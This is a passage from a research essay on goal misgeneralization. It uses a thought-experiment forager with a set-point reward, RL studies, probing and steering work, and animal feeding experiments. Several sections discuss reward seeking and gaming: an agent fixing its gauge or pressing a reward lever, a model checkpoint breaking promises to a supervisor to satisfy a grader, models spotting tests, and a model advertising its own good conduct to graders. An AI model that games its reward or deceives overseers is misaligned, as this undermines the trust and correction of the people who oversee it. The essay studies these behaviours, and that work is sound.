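Brown and Young then modelled the agents' preferences with ten numbers, whereas each network has 4.8 million weights. Their update rule contains the factor p(1 − p), which also slows the forager's learning as its choices become reliable. The rule also gives each feature its own learning rate. With its settings fitted to agents trained in one stage, the model predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. This is good evidence that arithmetic like the forager's can describe real networks, at least small ones that choose between objects.

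The evidence about order is weaker, because a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted nearly as well. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and trained each agent once. Their reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step that did not reach it, so the value of an object never depended on a need.

An agent may follow a cue even while observing that doing so reduces its reward. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. It trained beside an expert bot that always took the right route, and it could observe its own past reward. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong route, the agent followed that bot and accumulated penalties.

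This is some evidence against the reward-maximizer account, because the agent received the reward as an input and still didn't act on it. But the expert had always made exploration unnecessary, so the agent may never have learned how to respond to a penalty. Neither this reward nor those in CoinRun and the coloured maze had a set point.

### How much variety training needs

In CoinRun, agents generalized much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. The agent needed more varied training in another maze that Langosco and colleagues built. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

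*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose every level gives a score between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy fails in 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly then scores at most 0.01 below the best possible average. Training that stops within 0.01 of that average could therefore produce this agent, which would fail badly in environments where the proxy and the real goal usually diverge.

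Their theorem shows that such a policy can exist, but not that training will find it. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more broadly that any finite training set is consistent with vastly more policies than the ideal ones, and that deep learning tends to learn simple features that correlate with the right answer. But the number of flawed policies doesn't determine how often training arrives at one, so measuring that requires experiments.

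Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt Keys and Chests so that ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests and informative levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under standard training, agents kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the levels were informative. It also took about 10% in a maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, but 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish. With the 2% in CoinRun, these results suggest that the threshold varies by task.

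They also tested methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on a level. An agent that pursues a proxy has high regret on exactly the levels where the proxy fails, so these methods train it on more of them. In the corner maze, every regret-based method they tried worked when only 1% of levels were informative. The best method, which was given the highest possible score for each level, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. But in Keys and Chests, one method that estimated the highest score from experience did worse than standard training.

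None of these games used a set-point reward, since each piece of cheese or opened chest earned a point. But the method should also work for a forager that always eats. Such a forager falls furthest short of the best policy when it starts with a full store and plenty of berries, and a regret-based method would select those episodes if the simulator could produce them. The method could not correct a preference for the gauge reading over the energy if the two agreed in every episode it could choose.

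### Which proxies a set-point reward leaves in place

A set-point reward makes eating red things a mistake whenever the forager is full, whereas if every berry earned +1, it would never be a mistake in training. The essay *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022) suggests supplementing other rewards with the kind of feedback that limits animals' appetites, which could keep an AI system close to the conditions in which its reward is a good guide.

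The scarcity calculation shows a limit to this proposal. If the forager never had a surplus in training, the penalty for overeating was in the formula but never affected the weights. The essay says that the penalties must begin before the agent's behaviour moves far from familiar conditions. If the policy is frozen, the agent must also have received those penalties during training.

The table lists what a forager might pursue and the experience that would count against it in training.

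| Possible goal | Experience that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Eat red things at any reading | Red berries when the store is above the set point |
| Eat red things when the reading is low | Red things without energy, or nourishing things of another colour |
| Eat in the morning | Mornings with a full store and evenings with a low one |
| Keep the gauge reading at 60 | None, if the reward formula uses the same gauge |

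So a set-point reward discourages a fixed preference for red things only if the forager has had surpluses. It has no effect on the conditional preferences unless the designer also varies the field.

Adding red berries without energy to the field is a fairly weak remedy. Eating one leaves the drive unchanged, so the drive-reduction reward is zero and plain REINFORCE makes no update. If a baseline predicts a positive reward in that situation, the reward is lower than predicted, and the update makes eating less likely. Even then, to learn to avoid only the empty berries, the forager needs a cue, such as smell, that distinguishes them from the real ones.

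If the reward is calculated from the gauge reading, varying the berries or the light will not separate the two. In a simulation, the designer can instead calculate the reward from the true energy store and give the forager a gauge that sometimes sticks. If the forager also has another sign of its energy, such as legs that slow down when the store is low, training would then discourage relying on the gauge alone.

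## What would each account predict if the variable, the gauge, the reward and the cues were separated?

The forager's energy, its gauge reading, its reward and the colour of its food normally agree, so its ordinary behaviour can't show which goal it has acquired. After training, a designer can separate them one at a time and observe what the forager does.

Assume the designer has frozen the weights, so the forager can't acquire new habits during the tests. It has a camera, a taste sensor, a gauge and a short memory. Its legs slow down when its energy store runs low, which gives it some evidence about its energy besides the gauge reading. Yoshida and Man call such a body vulnerable, because its condition affects how well the agent can look after it.

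A forager that values the variable keeps its store near 60 units, as the designer hoped. One that follows the gauge keeps the reading near 60. A reward seeker does whatever it expects the formula to reward. The cue follower in the table eats red, sweet things regardless of its gauge reading, as a forager might if food had always been scarce in training.

The reward-maximizer account predicts that the forager will match the reward column in every row. The learned-proxy account also predicts that it will match a single column throughout, probably the gauge or a cue. Under shard theory, the forager could match different columns in different situations, such as the cue when a berry is in view and the gauge when none is.

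| What the designer changes | Values the variable | Follows the gauge | Seeks reward | Follows a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge reads 80 while the store holds 10 | Eats, if it trusts its slow legs | Doesn't eat | Eats if reward comes from the true store, but not if it comes from the gauge | Eats |
| Berries look and taste the same but hold no energy | Eats a few, then looks elsewhere | Eats a few, then looks elsewhere | Eats a few, then looks elsewhere, unless reward depends on taste | Keeps eating |
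| Food is far more plentiful than in training | Stops near 60 | Stops near 60 | Stops near 60 | Eats until the store can hold no more |
| The set point moves from 60 to 80 | Stays near 60, unless the target affects its inputs | Stays near 60, unless the target affects its inputs | Moves to 80, if it knows about the change | Carries on as before |
| A lever pays reward and changes nothing else | Ignores the lever | Ignores the lever | Presses it, if it knows that the lever pays | Ignores it, unless it looks like a berry |
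| The forager can fix its gauge at 60 for good | Refuses, if it foresees the harm | Fixes it | Fixes it if reward comes from the gauge, but not if it comes from the true store | Ignores the chance |

Only the rows for the moved set point and the lever can distinguish a reward seeker from the other foragers. In the other four rows, if the program computes reward from the true store, a reward seeker behaves like a forager that values the variable. If the program uses the gauge instead, it behaves like a forager that follows the gauge. This assumes that the reward seeker knows which one the program uses, which it would not have learned from training with an accurate gauge.

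### The six tests

Suppose the gauge reads 70 units too high. A berry would then raise the store from 10 to 20 and the reading from 80 to 90, so eating it earns +10 if reward is calculated from the store and −10 if it is calculated from the gauge. A forager that follows the gauge starves, because the gauge still reads 70 when the store is empty. A forager that values its energy will eat only if it treats its slow legs as better evidence of its energy level than the gauge. If the gauge was accurate in training, the forager would have had little reason to learn that slow legs indicate low energy.

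The first few bites of the empty berries don't show what the forager values, because it can't yet tell these berries from real ones. By the tenth bite, its reading hasn't risen and its legs haven't recovered, so a forager that cares about either should try another part of the field. It needs its memory to do this, because a network that reacts only to its current inputs meets the same red patch and the same low reading each time, and will keep eating regardless of what it values. The reward seeker may also keep eating if its reward depends on an estimate from taste, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of animals.

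The test with plentiful food doesn't require memory, but it detects only a fixed appetite for red things. A forager that eats red things when its reading is low would stop near 60 in this test but still eat the empty berries in the other, so the designer needs both tests. The designer should also measure the forager's energy store rather than the berries it gathers, because a forager that values its energy and plans ahead might save berries for a future famine without eating them.

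The designer moves the set point by editing the reward formula, without changing the network. At 70 units, a berry used to earn −10, and with the target at 80 it earns +10. A reward seeker that knows this will eat at 70, while the others have no reason to change. But some designers give the network the distance from the target instead of the raw reading. Moving the target then changes the network's input, and even a forager that doesn't value reward will move to 80.

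Pressing the lever gives a reward of 10, the same as eating a berry at 40 units. A hungry forager offered both must therefore choose between reward without food and food with the same reward. A stricter version would give no reward for the berry, which is closer to the choice in Turner's test for a reward optimizer. The weights must stay frozen throughout, because otherwise any of the four foragers could learn to press the lever habitually.

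The designer should offer the wedge when berries are scarce, because a well-fed reward seeker gains little from it and won't use it if the effort outweighs that gain. Even then, a forager might refuse either because it values its energy or because it doesn't foresee what the wedge would do. Offering several false settings, some above the true level and some below, would reveal a forager with two opposing shards, since it might accept one setting and refuse another.

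### Where behaviour misleads

When the gauge is wrong, a forager that never learned that slow legs mean low energy behaves like one that values the gauge reading over its energy. The designer can test for this by disconnecting the gauge. If the forager then eats more when its legs slow, it can use that cue, so inability alone doesn't explain why it followed the false reading.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a similar check on their mice. When an agent scored badly at finding cheese, they scored it again on the proxy, with one point for reaching the corner. These agents did well on the second score, so they could still find their way around the maze but were using that skill to reach the corner.

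The lever raises the opposite difficulty, since a frozen policy can't respond to a reward it never receives. Even a reward-seeking forager will ignore the lever if its inputs don't include the reward and nothing else indicates that the lever delivers it. To avoid this, the designer could include the latest reward among the inputs during training. With a language model, researchers can instead change what the model believes about its reward.

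Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested such a separation on checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents saying that the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

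The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after receiving documents that described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% of the time after receiving documents that described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate was already near 87% before it received any documents, so most of the difference between its two rates came from the honesty documents.

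Højmark and colleagues used two authorities with opposite preferences because a simpler version of their test had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. With two opposed authorities, the researchers correctly identified whether each of three test models had learned to please graders, users or the leadership. The method doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Some models also recognized the set-up as a test and chose what they thought the testers wanted.

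These results are stronger evidence for reward-seeking than hardcoded test answers, because the model's choice changed with its belief about the reward. But the models were satisfying a grader, and the task gave them no way to interfere with the reward signal.

Mixed values cause trouble even when the forager has every relevant ability and input. Suppose it eats with probability

σ(w·g + l·e)

where g is +1 for a low reading and −1 for a high one, e is +1 for slow legs and −1 for fast ones, and w and l are the weights on each. With a high reading and slow legs, the probability is σ(l − w). If the weights are equal, the forager eats half the berries it meets. It would also eat half of them if the unfamiliar combination confused it and it acted at random.

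Adding tests helps, especially if researchers estimate the weights from some tests and use them to predict the results of the others, as Brown and Young did with agents from more than 100 training pipelines.

Even a long list of tests leaves some situations out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an agent trained on code that an engineer has labelled correctly. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or the label the engineer would give, and these labels differ only on adversarial code.

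### Reading and altering a network's activations

Researchers can also examine the network itself with probes, small classifiers trained to recover some quantity from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs). For the forager, they could train probes for stored energy, drive and predicted reward, using episodes in which these differ. The drive is 20 at both 40 and 80 units of stored energy, so a probe for drive should give the same output at both levels and a probe for energy should give different ones. At 40 units, the forager should expect more reward beside a berry bush than in a bare field, although its drive is the same in both places. Researchers again need a faulty gauge to separate energy from the gauge's reading.

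A probe can find information that the forager doesn't use. The reading is an input, so a probe could probably recover it from an early layer of almost any network. To test whether the forager uses the information, the researchers have to alter the activations and watch its choices. Suppose they shift the forager's internal estimate of its energy from 60 to 20 and leave the reading at 60. If the forager starts eating, its eating depends on the estimate and not only on the reading.

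Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used this combination on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, they trained a probe on the network's activations to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than similar ones given the raw board, so the network had computed information that is hard to read from the board alone. Altering the representations that the probes found steered the agent to form and carry out different plans. The agent had learned without an explicit model of its world, so the result supports Gwern's claim that such training can produce an agent that plans.

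Goals may leave no detectable trace in a network's weights. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers trained on the weights could not tell which task each network had learned. The paper's explanation is that so many different sets of weights can realize the same goal that they have no common signature.

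This is a good reason not to expect a probe trained on one forager to work on another. It has less bearing on activations within a single network. Two networks can have their units in a different order and still behave identically, so raw weights are especially hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports more success with activations. Probes of a language model moving through a grid recovered a rough map, including the agent's position and goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map.

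### The network that looked for cheese

The most detailed study of a goal inside a trained agent is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised. It examines a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO, always placing the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

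Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using three distances, they predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. An agent that weighed only the length of each route would not use the straight-line distance, so this result fits a shard that nearby cheese activates. The support is modest, because the predictions were wrong for more than a sixth of the choices.

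About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 channels, the high values moved with the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the network's preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels mainly encode the cheese's location but also something else.

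Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze. In 13-by-13 mazes, the typical probability of each step along the route to a chosen square averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also have tracked it in ways the researchers hadn't found.

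They also recorded the network's activations with and without cheese and subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the same difference had no effect. After the subtraction, the network often behaved just as if it could no longer detect the cheese, so the edit may have changed what it detected without changing its goal.

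Editing the forager's perception is still useful, because its designer wants to know whether eating depends on the estimated energy or the reading, and changing one estimate at a time tests that. It wouldn't show whether the network contains a target of 60, because a forager with only a learned switch would also respond to the edit.

A later study of a similar network gives a reason not to look for one unit per goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes an agent that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in order before reaching a gem. The same channels represented all four objects at different activation levels. In a maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key 94% of the time. A forager might likewise represent hunger and thirst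 as different activation levels in shared channels, so deleting a supposed hunger channel could disturb both. According to the thesis, though, adding a constant may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one it normally uses.

Deleting a representation can also have no visible effect when the network has a redundant one. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose output encodes the next step a coding model is about to take. Transplanting that output into a program in another language usually made the model carry out the same step there. Yet when they blocked these heads from reading the task, the model still did most steps correctly, and its accuracy dropped sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. So if a forager kept regulating after someone removed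 its energy estimate, that would not prove it had never used one.

### Representations of reward

To test the reward-maximizer account in this way, researchers need to find a representation of reward and show that the agent acts for its sake. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) provide some evidence on the first in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They found that under 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict whether a language model would answer a problem correctly. Setting the top 1% of these "value neurons" to zero in a single layer cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Zeroing random units left accuracy at 74.6%. Recall of facts hardly changed.

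Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The result also wouldn't show that the model wants to be right, because a model could use an estimate of its progress to decide what to try next, and losing that estimate would ruin its reasoning. Likewise, a probe should find predicted reward in any forager whose critic shares a layer with its policy, whatever that forager values. A better test would be to raise the network's prediction of reward from the lever and see whether the forager walks over to it.

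Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes an experiment closer to that test. Researchers compared the model's activations on a sentence about writing code with its activations on versions that also mentioned a grader scoring the work. They then steered the model away from the difference during coding tasks. It flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct less and received less reward for its behaviour. The steering mainly changed how the model presented its work and had little apparent effect on how it solved the problems. Rewriting the tasks to look more like real use also reduced these habits but lowered the model's awareness of a grader only modestly, so the habits didn't depend on that awareness alone.

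## Do animals work for the state of the body or for the taste of food and water?

Experimenters separated the taste of food and water from their effects on the body decades before anyone trained a network on a set-point reward. They put water into animals' stomachs through a tube, bypassing the tongue, and offered them saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Like the forager, animals find food more rewarding when they are hungry, so these experiments can suggest whether a learner is likely to come to value sweetness, stored energy or something in between.

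The comparison between animals and the forager has weaknesses. Evolution built the circuits that produce an animal's rewards, so nobody has a formula for them. It also gave animals some of their tastes before they learn anything. Researchers don't know whether brains learn by anything like gradient descent. An animal also keeps learning during a test, whereas a designer can freeze the forager's weights.

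### Water and milk by two routes

In an experiment McFarland reported in 1969, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water, which they drank. The green key then stopped delivering water and a yellow key appeared. Pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount straight into the stomach, through a surgical opening, for the other. Both groups gradually gave up on the green key. The first group soon took up the yellow key, then pecked less as it drank its fill. The second group never took it up, although the water would have relieved its thirst.

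McFarland also split the water between the two routes, in proportions that varied by group. The animals stopped responding after the same total amount, whatever the split. Delivery to the mouth thus determined whether the animals learned to peck, but not when they stopped.

Pecking may also have dropped because the animals habituated to the taste. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, a review, treats food and water in the mouth as sensory stimuli that become less rewarding with repetition, however full the animal is. If habituation were the whole explanation, animals that received half their water by fistula should have gone on for longer, because they tasted only half as much, but they did not.

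Timing is harder to rule out as the reason the second group failed. Water in the stomach takes time to absorb, and by then the animal has done many other things. The animal might value relief from thirst but get it too late for credit assignment to connect it with the peck.

Miller and Kessen (1952) found that milk injected directly into the stomach could serve as a reward for learning, although rats learned faster when they drank it. They took this as support for Hull's theory that food is rewarding because it reduces hunger. Related experiments had given rats 14 cc of milk by either route, then measured their hunger by how fast they worked for food or how much milk they drank in ten minutes. Drinking the milk reduced hunger more than injecting it, so on Hull's theory it should also be the stronger reward.

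That difference doesn't fit McFarland's finding that only the total matters for satiation. Food and water may work differently, or a test straight after the meal may detect an effect of taste that is gone by the end of a longer session.

Neurons that help an animal learn about a food can also be separate from those that make it stop eating. In *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, researchers silenced a group of brainstem neurons in mice while the mice licked a liquid food. The mice ate the same amount as before, in meals of the same size, whether or not they had been fasting. But they needed the activity of these neurons during eating to learn about tastes.

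### A reward based on an estimate

Keramati and Gutkin explain McFarland's results with their assumption that reward depends on an estimate based on taste. If K is the true effect of food or water on the body and K̂ is the animal's estimate of it, the reward r and the body's next state h′ are:

r = D(h) − D(h + K̂)

h′ = h + K

The model sets K̂ equal to K for water by mouth and to zero for water by fistula. With the fistula, the simulated animals therefore get no reward from the yellow key and don't learn to press it. When half the water goes in by each route, K̂ settles at half of K. The animals then respond more slowly than when it all comes by mouth, but they stop at the same total because the full amount has reached the body. The model predicts that animals will fill up sooner when more of the water comes by mouth, since they will work faster.

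A reward based on an estimate can arrive while the animal is still eating, when it is easy to connect with what the animal just did. Dopamine neurons, which are thought to signal the difference between actual and predicted reward, respond immediately to unexpected food.

But the zero for the fistula is an assumption. Keramati and Gutkin cite Miller and Kessen's work as evidence that food delivered into a vein, and in some cases into the stomach, is not rewarding. The rats in that study did learn from milk in the stomach, so the model would need a K̂ above zero for them, and the gut would have to contribute to the estimate too.

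Suppose the forager's reward works this way. The drive is simply the store's distance from 60. Each berry still adds ten units to the store, but its taste may suggest a different amount. The table gives the reward for one berry.

| Store before eating | Taste suggests 5 units | Taste suggests 10 units | Taste suggests 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +5 | +10 | +20 |
| 50 | +5 | +10 | 0 |
| 55 | +5 | 0 | −10 |
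| 60 | −5 | −10 | −20 |

A berry that tastes twice as nourishing as it is attracts a hungry forager more strongly but also makes it stop eating sooner. If the forager eats whenever the reward is positive, it eats when its store drops just below 50. The store then rises to about 60 and drifts down again, averaging about 55. If the berry tastes only half as nourishing as it is, the average is about 62.5. In general, the average is about h* + (K − K̂)/2, where h* is the set point, K is the berry's actual nourishment and K̂ is the nourishment its taste suggests, so a forager that overestimates real food eats slightly too little.

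Empty food is more dangerous. Suppose a berry tastes like ten units but contains none. A forager at 40 units earns 10 for each one it eats, because its store never rises. With γ = 0.9, an endless supply is worth 100, ignoring the energy the forager burns. It would earn only 10 + 9 = 19 from two real berries, which would bring it to its set point and leave it nothing more to gain. A forager that maximized this reward would therefore choose the empty berries and starve. A true drive-reduction reward limits how much the forager can gain, but this one doesn't, because it repeatedly rewards the same reduction without that reduction ever happening.

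Set-point rewards for artificial agents usually avoid this problem. In Yoshida and colleagues' formula, for example, the reward depends on the actual change in the internal state.

### Saccharin

Sheffield and Roby used saccharin in 1950 to challenge Hull's theory. Rats prefer a saccharin solution to water and will learn new behaviour to get it, though it has no calories and doesn't reduce how much food they eat. Valenstein and Weber, in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, quote Sheffield and Roby's description of their studies as "essentially sham-feeding experiments".

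Hungry animals kept responding to saccharin even though its sweetness repeatedly failed to bring any energy. If rats liked it only because sweetness had previously come with energy, the attraction should have faded. The persistence led Sheffield and Roby to regard the taste as rewarding in itself, as Warren and Warren (1966) recount in *Soluble Saccharin Preference*, but Warren and Warren proposed a nutritive basis for it. Later experimenters also removed the water, which might have been a reward for thirsty rats. They trained rats to run down a runway for dry pellets of saccharin and clay, and the rats showed no sign of giving up after 250 trials.

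Keramati and Gutkin propose that saccharin appeals to animals because they overestimate its effect on the body. Such an estimate could be learned or fixed by evolution. A learned estimate should fall with experience of saccharin, so the rats' persistence suggests either that evolution fixed the estimate or that rats like sweetness regardless of the energy they expect from it. Saccharin should be unrewarding or even unpleasant to an animal above its set point if its appeal depends on estimated energy, but not necessarily if the animal simply likes sweetness.

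Hunger seems to affect whether rats choose taste or calories. Valenstein reported in 1967 that well-fed rats preferred glucose solutions of 3% or stronger to a saccharin solution, but rats whose food had been restricted for 30 days preferred the saccharin to the 3% glucose. This did not always happen, but when it did, the rats risked starving unnecessarily, much like the forager with its empty berries.

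Valenstein and Weber showed that saccharin affects the body, but this doesn't help Hull's theory much, because the effect doesn't appear to meet a bodily need. They injected rats with insulin, which lowers blood sugar, usually after giving them saccharin, glucose or plain water to drink. Glucose protected the rats. Across nine tests, significantly more rats died after drinking saccharin than after drinking water. In one test, all the saccharin rats died, compared with two-thirds of the water rats. A substance that strengthens the effect of insulin would be expected to make a shortage of blood sugar worse.

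The thesis *Conditioned Hypoglycemia* attributes the effect to learning. Sugar normally follows a sweet taste, so the body learns to lower its blood sugar in preparation. In its experiments, saccharin alone lowered blood sugar. This response disappeared after long access to saccharin but not after long access to glucose.

The body's response to sweetness could therefore be corrected, while the rats in the other experiments kept wanting saccharin. This compares different experiments, but it suggests that sweetness feeds into at least two processes and that only one of them readily adjusts to saccharin's lack of calories. Swithers and Davidson suggest that if sweetness becomes a worse predictor of calories as animals learn about saccharin, they may respond less well to real sugar and end up eating more or using less energy.

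### Why the model needs something else for overeating

An overestimate of energy explains why a hungry animal would want saccharin but, as the forager's arithmetic shows, not why an animal would overeat. Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating with their constant bonus for very palatable food. They introduced it because experiments had shown that stimulating the brain's reward circuits can keep animals eating long after they have met their energy needs.

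Simulated agents began 50 units below their set point and were given either ordinary food or palatable food with the same number of calories. They reached the set point on ordinary food, but ate more of the palatable food and rose above it. When both foods were available, the agents preferred the palatable one and again stayed above the set point.

Keramati and Gutkin point out that the bonus, which acts like a higher set point, is also equivalent to underestimating the body's state by the same amount. If the bonus moved a forager's target from 60 to 65, the forager would eat exactly as if its gauge read five units too low. We couldn't tell from its eating alone whether it liked the taste, had a higher target or misjudged how full it was.

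### Nutrients that bypass the mouth

Other experiments show that nutrients can reinforce behaviour even when the animal doesn't taste them. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) describes an early demonstration from 1968. Holman gave hungry rats a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, then infused eggnog into their stomachs. On alternate days, he gave them a different flavour and infused water. When he later offered both flavours without any infusion, the flavour paired with eggnog made up about 65% of what the rats drank. The preference lasted only 20 minutes.

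In 1988, Sclafani and Nissenbaum found a much stronger effect. Their rats could eat as much ordinary food as they wanted and received a carbohydrate infusion whenever they drank a particular flavour. They came to prefer that flavour 96% of the time. Since these rats were not short of food, correcting an energy deficit can't be the only reason nutrients are reinforcing.

The reward may depend on sensors that detect particular nutrients rather than on the energy those nutrients provide. Hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with infusions of a glucose-like substance that provides no energy, but not a flavour paired with fructose, which does provide energy. Sclafani and colleagues traced the difference to a protein in the gut that binds glucose but not fructose. Other sensors respond to fat, and there is evidence that the vein from the gut to the liver also helps detect glucose.

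These experiments show that taste is not the only source of reward, but they don't show that the animal's energy level is the source. The glucose-like substance activates the gut sensor without supplying energy, just as saccharin tastes sweet without supplying energy. Fructose supplies energy but doesn't activate the sensor. In the forager's terms, the reward depends on a second gauge further along the chain from food to energy level.

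It is less certain whether animals will work for nutrients that produce no sensation in the mouth. Earlier researchers reported that rats would press a bar for food delivered directly to the stomach, but Holman could not reproduce the result at first. He noticed that the original food was refrigerated and ran through a tube in the nose, so the rats could feel the cold in their throats. With warm food, or a tube that bypassed the throat, they were much less likely to press. The few that did seemed to be chewing the bar, and when Holman used a retractable bar that limited licking, the rats stopped responding.

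Rats did press when the food in the stomach came with a weak saccharin solution, which they would not press for alone. Holman concluded that the food raised the value of the sensations that accompanied it, rather than directly reinforcing pressing. The result also fits the idea that an immediate taste helps the animal connect its action with a delayed benefit.

More recently, de Araujo and colleagues trained hungry mice to lick a dry spout for infusions of fat into the stomach. The spout smelled of food at first, but after four one-hour sessions the mice kept licking without the smell. They licked more when the fat was more dilute, which kept their hourly calories roughly constant. This is strong evidence that something beyond the mouth can guide how much an animal works. Holman could still have objected that licking provides a sensation of its own, and when Sclafani wrote in 2016, nobody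 had repeated the work with a retractable bar. Mice also licked for glucose but not for fructose with the same calories, so the regulation depended on what the body's sensors could detect.

### Thirst neurons that anticipate the body

Brain recordings make the question even harder to answer, because the animal's internal gauge also anticipates the effect of a drink. The subfornical organ, a small brain region, contains neurons that promote thirst. According to the literature review *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis*, eating activates these neurons rapidly and drinking inhibits them. Drinking relieves thirst within minutes, before the body has absorbed the water.

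Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, studied sham drinking, in which animals drink but don't absorb the water. The animals' thirst neurons still quickly became less active. The drop was proportional to the amount they drank and lasted for tens of minutes after they stopped. It required water to pass through the mouth; licking or swallowing alone was not enough.

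The response weakened with repeated sham drinking, so the animals must have learned it. Experiments with very salty water showed that the learning works in both directions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the quick relief from thirst is a learned prediction of the body's future state.

A forager whose food took time to digest would benefit from a gauge like this. Suppose its store is at 40 units, it eats one berry per step, and each berry takes ten steps to reach the store. If it judged its hunger by the store alone, it would eat ten berries before noticing any change, and the store would later fill to its limit of 100. A gauge that added ten units at every bite would read 60 after two berries, and the forager would stop.

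Keramati and Gutkin's model has no such gauge. In their equations, a drink that never reaches the body can be rewarding but can't reduce thirst, because only K changes the internal state. The sham-drinking results suggest that K̂ can also temporarily change the brain's representation of that state. But McFarland's animals stopped at the same total whichever route the water took, so the brain may later correct the mouth's effect, depending on whether the expected water arrives.

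This correction gives the body's real condition an indirect role. The brain can learn from it how much relief to expect from a mouthful of water, even if the immediate reward comes from the expectation. The forager has no equivalent correction, so if its gauge drifts after training, no later experience will recalibrate it.

### What the animal has learned to want

The experiments point to different links because some test what makes an animal learn, while others test what makes it stop or what its brain registers.

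| Finding | What it measures | Link it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty animals learn a key for water by mouth but not by fistula | Learning | Sensation in the mouth, or an estimate based on it |
| Animals stop after the same total of water by either route | Stopping | Water that has reached the body |
| Rats learn from milk in the stomach, but faster from milk they drink | Learning | Both the mouth and something beyond it |
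| Rats keep working for saccharin | Learning and persistence | Sweetness |
| A glucose-like substance without energy reinforces a flavour, but fructose doesn't | Learning | A sensor in the gut |
| Sham drinking quiets thirst neurons | The brain's gauge | Predicted hydration |

None of the learning results shows by itself that the animal wants the thing that produced the reward. A gut sensor may cause a rat to learn to like a flavour even if the rat has no interest in stimulating that sensor.

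An animal's choices after the nutrients stop are better evidence. Sclafani reports that the well-fed rats continued to prefer the flavour for four to 40 days when it came with an infusion of water or no infusion, as the learned-proxy account predicts. But the rats might still have expected the nutrients to return, or have been slow to notice that they were gone, since other food was always available.

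In a similar test, Trojniar and Cytawa (1976) trained rats to press a bar for liquid food by mouth, then delivered the food to the stomach instead. The rats pressed vigorously in the first session after the switch, but their pressing declined over the next nine, as it did in rats that received water or nothing. Rats that received morphine in the stomach kept pressing throughout, which suggests that neither taste nor nourishment is necessary to sustain the behaviour.

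The first session is the closest of these to a test with frozen weights, because the rats had little time to learn about the new arrangement. Their pressing then could have been a habit or an attempt to get the taste they remembered. The later decline shows that food in the stomach did not sustain the pressing, but it doesn't show which of the two explains the first session.

While a rat's need stays the same, it is just as hard to tell whether the rat wants a flavour for itself or for the relief it expects, because it will choose the same bottle either way. Its choice should depend on which it wants once the need changes after training, as happens when an animal suddenly runs short of salt.

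## Does what an animal wants change as soon as its need changes?

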